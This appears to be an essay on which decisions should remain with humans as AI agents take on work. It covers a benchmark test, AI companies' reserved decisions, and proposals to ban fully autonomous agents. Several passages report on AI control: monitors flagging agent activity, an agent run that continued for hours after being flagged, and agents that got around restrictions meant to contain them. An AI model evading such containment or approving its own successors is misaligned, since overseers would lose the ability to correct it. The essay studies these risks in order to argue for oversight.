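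*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, takes a milder approach. In one test, a user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. The assistant scores well if it hands the decision back to the user. In early trials the models always did, so the researchers made the test harder by having users argue, for instance, that they were too stressed to decide. The researchers assume only that people shouldn't rely on current language models for such decisions in a brief exchange.

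People seem to want to keep some tasks for themselves because they value doing them. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents who worried that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted an AI to do less of it. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers controlled for other factors. These findings support asking users before important steps, but they don't show that users should be unable to approve those steps in advance.

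Valente's core makes more sense if it distinguishes what people owe to others from what concerns only themselves. Anna can't release herself from what she owes Tom, though Tom can tell her that a message is fine. If she wants an agent to choose her career, she may be foolish, but she bears most of the consequences. Asking her to confirm would protect her from accidents, but forbidding her to delegate the choice would override the judgement that the rule is meant to protect.

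### What AI companies reserve for people

AI companies face the same question in their own laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to describe how these companies pass the work of building AI to agents, starting with doing the work, then reviewing it, and finally deciding what to do. Deciding includes setting the direction of research and authorising steps where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

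The first two stages are well advanced. Agents write more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Its model Claude "led" under 1 per cent of its research and development work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results.

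People still make the major decisions at AI companies, such as whether to release a model. But Pistillo and colleagues find that the companies barely say which decisions they would keep for people however capable agents became. Anthropic is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" but hasn't said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list, which might include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. They also want companies to report any time an agent makes one of these decisions anyway.

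The reason for such a list is safety. A faulty agent that could approve its own successors might pass on its faults, and each generation would be harder to correct. The dignity argument hardly applies, because starting a training run doesn't decide what happens to an identified applicant or patient. Moor's view fits better, since choosing what research to pursue is close to choosing basic goals, a choice he reserved for humans.

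Commercial pressure works against reserving decisions for humans. Anthropic reports that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person, and every reserved decision adds to the wait. Waiting can also be dangerous. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues list shutting down agents among the decisions companies might reserve. It would be safer to let software stop an agent immediately and require a person only to restart it.

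### From reserved decisions to a ban on agents

Some researchers go further and oppose building the most autonomous agents at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the "fully autonomous" agent writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set. They examine 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the risks grow as people give up control. They prefer "semi-autonomous" agents, which leave people some control.

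Dignity isn't one of the 14 values, and Mitchell and colleagues don't claim that a correct decision by an agent wrongs anyone. Someone who wanted to reach their conclusion from reserved decisions would need a longer argument:

1. Humans must make certain decisions about people.
2. Fully autonomous agents would make some of those decisions.
3. The only way to prevent this is not to build such agents.
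4. Preventing it matters more than anything the agents could achieve.
5. So nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

The second premise isn't true of every such agent. An agent that writes and runs its own code to search for mathematical proofs makes no decisions about people. But the benefits software does, and it could be at the second-lowest of the five levels, where a model only chooses between two paths that people have written, such as "pay" and "refuse". Whether a system makes reserved decisions therefore depends little on how autonomous it is.

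The third premise is stronger. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent free to write any code could override human control, and Pistillo and colleagues report that agents have already got around restrictions meant to contain them. But a limit on decisions doesn't have to depend on the agent obeying it. The law could treat a dismissal or a refusal of benefits as having no effect until a named person had made it, even if an agent had already sent the letter. German law may similarly treat a discretionary decision by a machine as void.

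This works for formal decisions but much less well when an applicant gets no reply. If the agent never invites an applicant, there is no letter for a court to annul. The charity would have to account for all 400 applications, including those that nobody answered.

The fourth premise has become harder to defend. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents. Agents that write and run code have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and now do much of the programming at leading AI companies. Whether these agents count as fully autonomous depends on what "beyond predefined constraints" means. The ban would cover tools that programmers use every day if an agent confined to a closed test environment counts, but would affect few present systems if it doesn't.

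None of this refutes the argument from risk, which doesn't depend on the dignity argument. But Mitchell and colleagues' best historical example supports a narrower rule. In 1980 American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. That is a good reason to keep the decision to launch in human hands, but not to do without computers that watch for missiles.

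Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define the term differently, as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments, mostly about risks such as deception, bias and cyberattacks, and they reject any time limit on their position because some of these risks have none. Their definition is closer to Moor's concern, since a system that chose its own aims would be making the choice he reserved for humans. But they would allow AI that develops its own objectives under responsible human oversight, so they are proposing a condition on its use.

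If the aim is to protect people from having a machine decide their fate, a limit on decisions serves it much better than a ban on agents. The limit would let an agent look for proofs or draft the charity's advert, but not close an application. It would be harder to write and enforce, because someone has to identify the steps that matter and trace them through the process. A ban on fully autonomous agents would be simpler, but it would not affect the benefits software.
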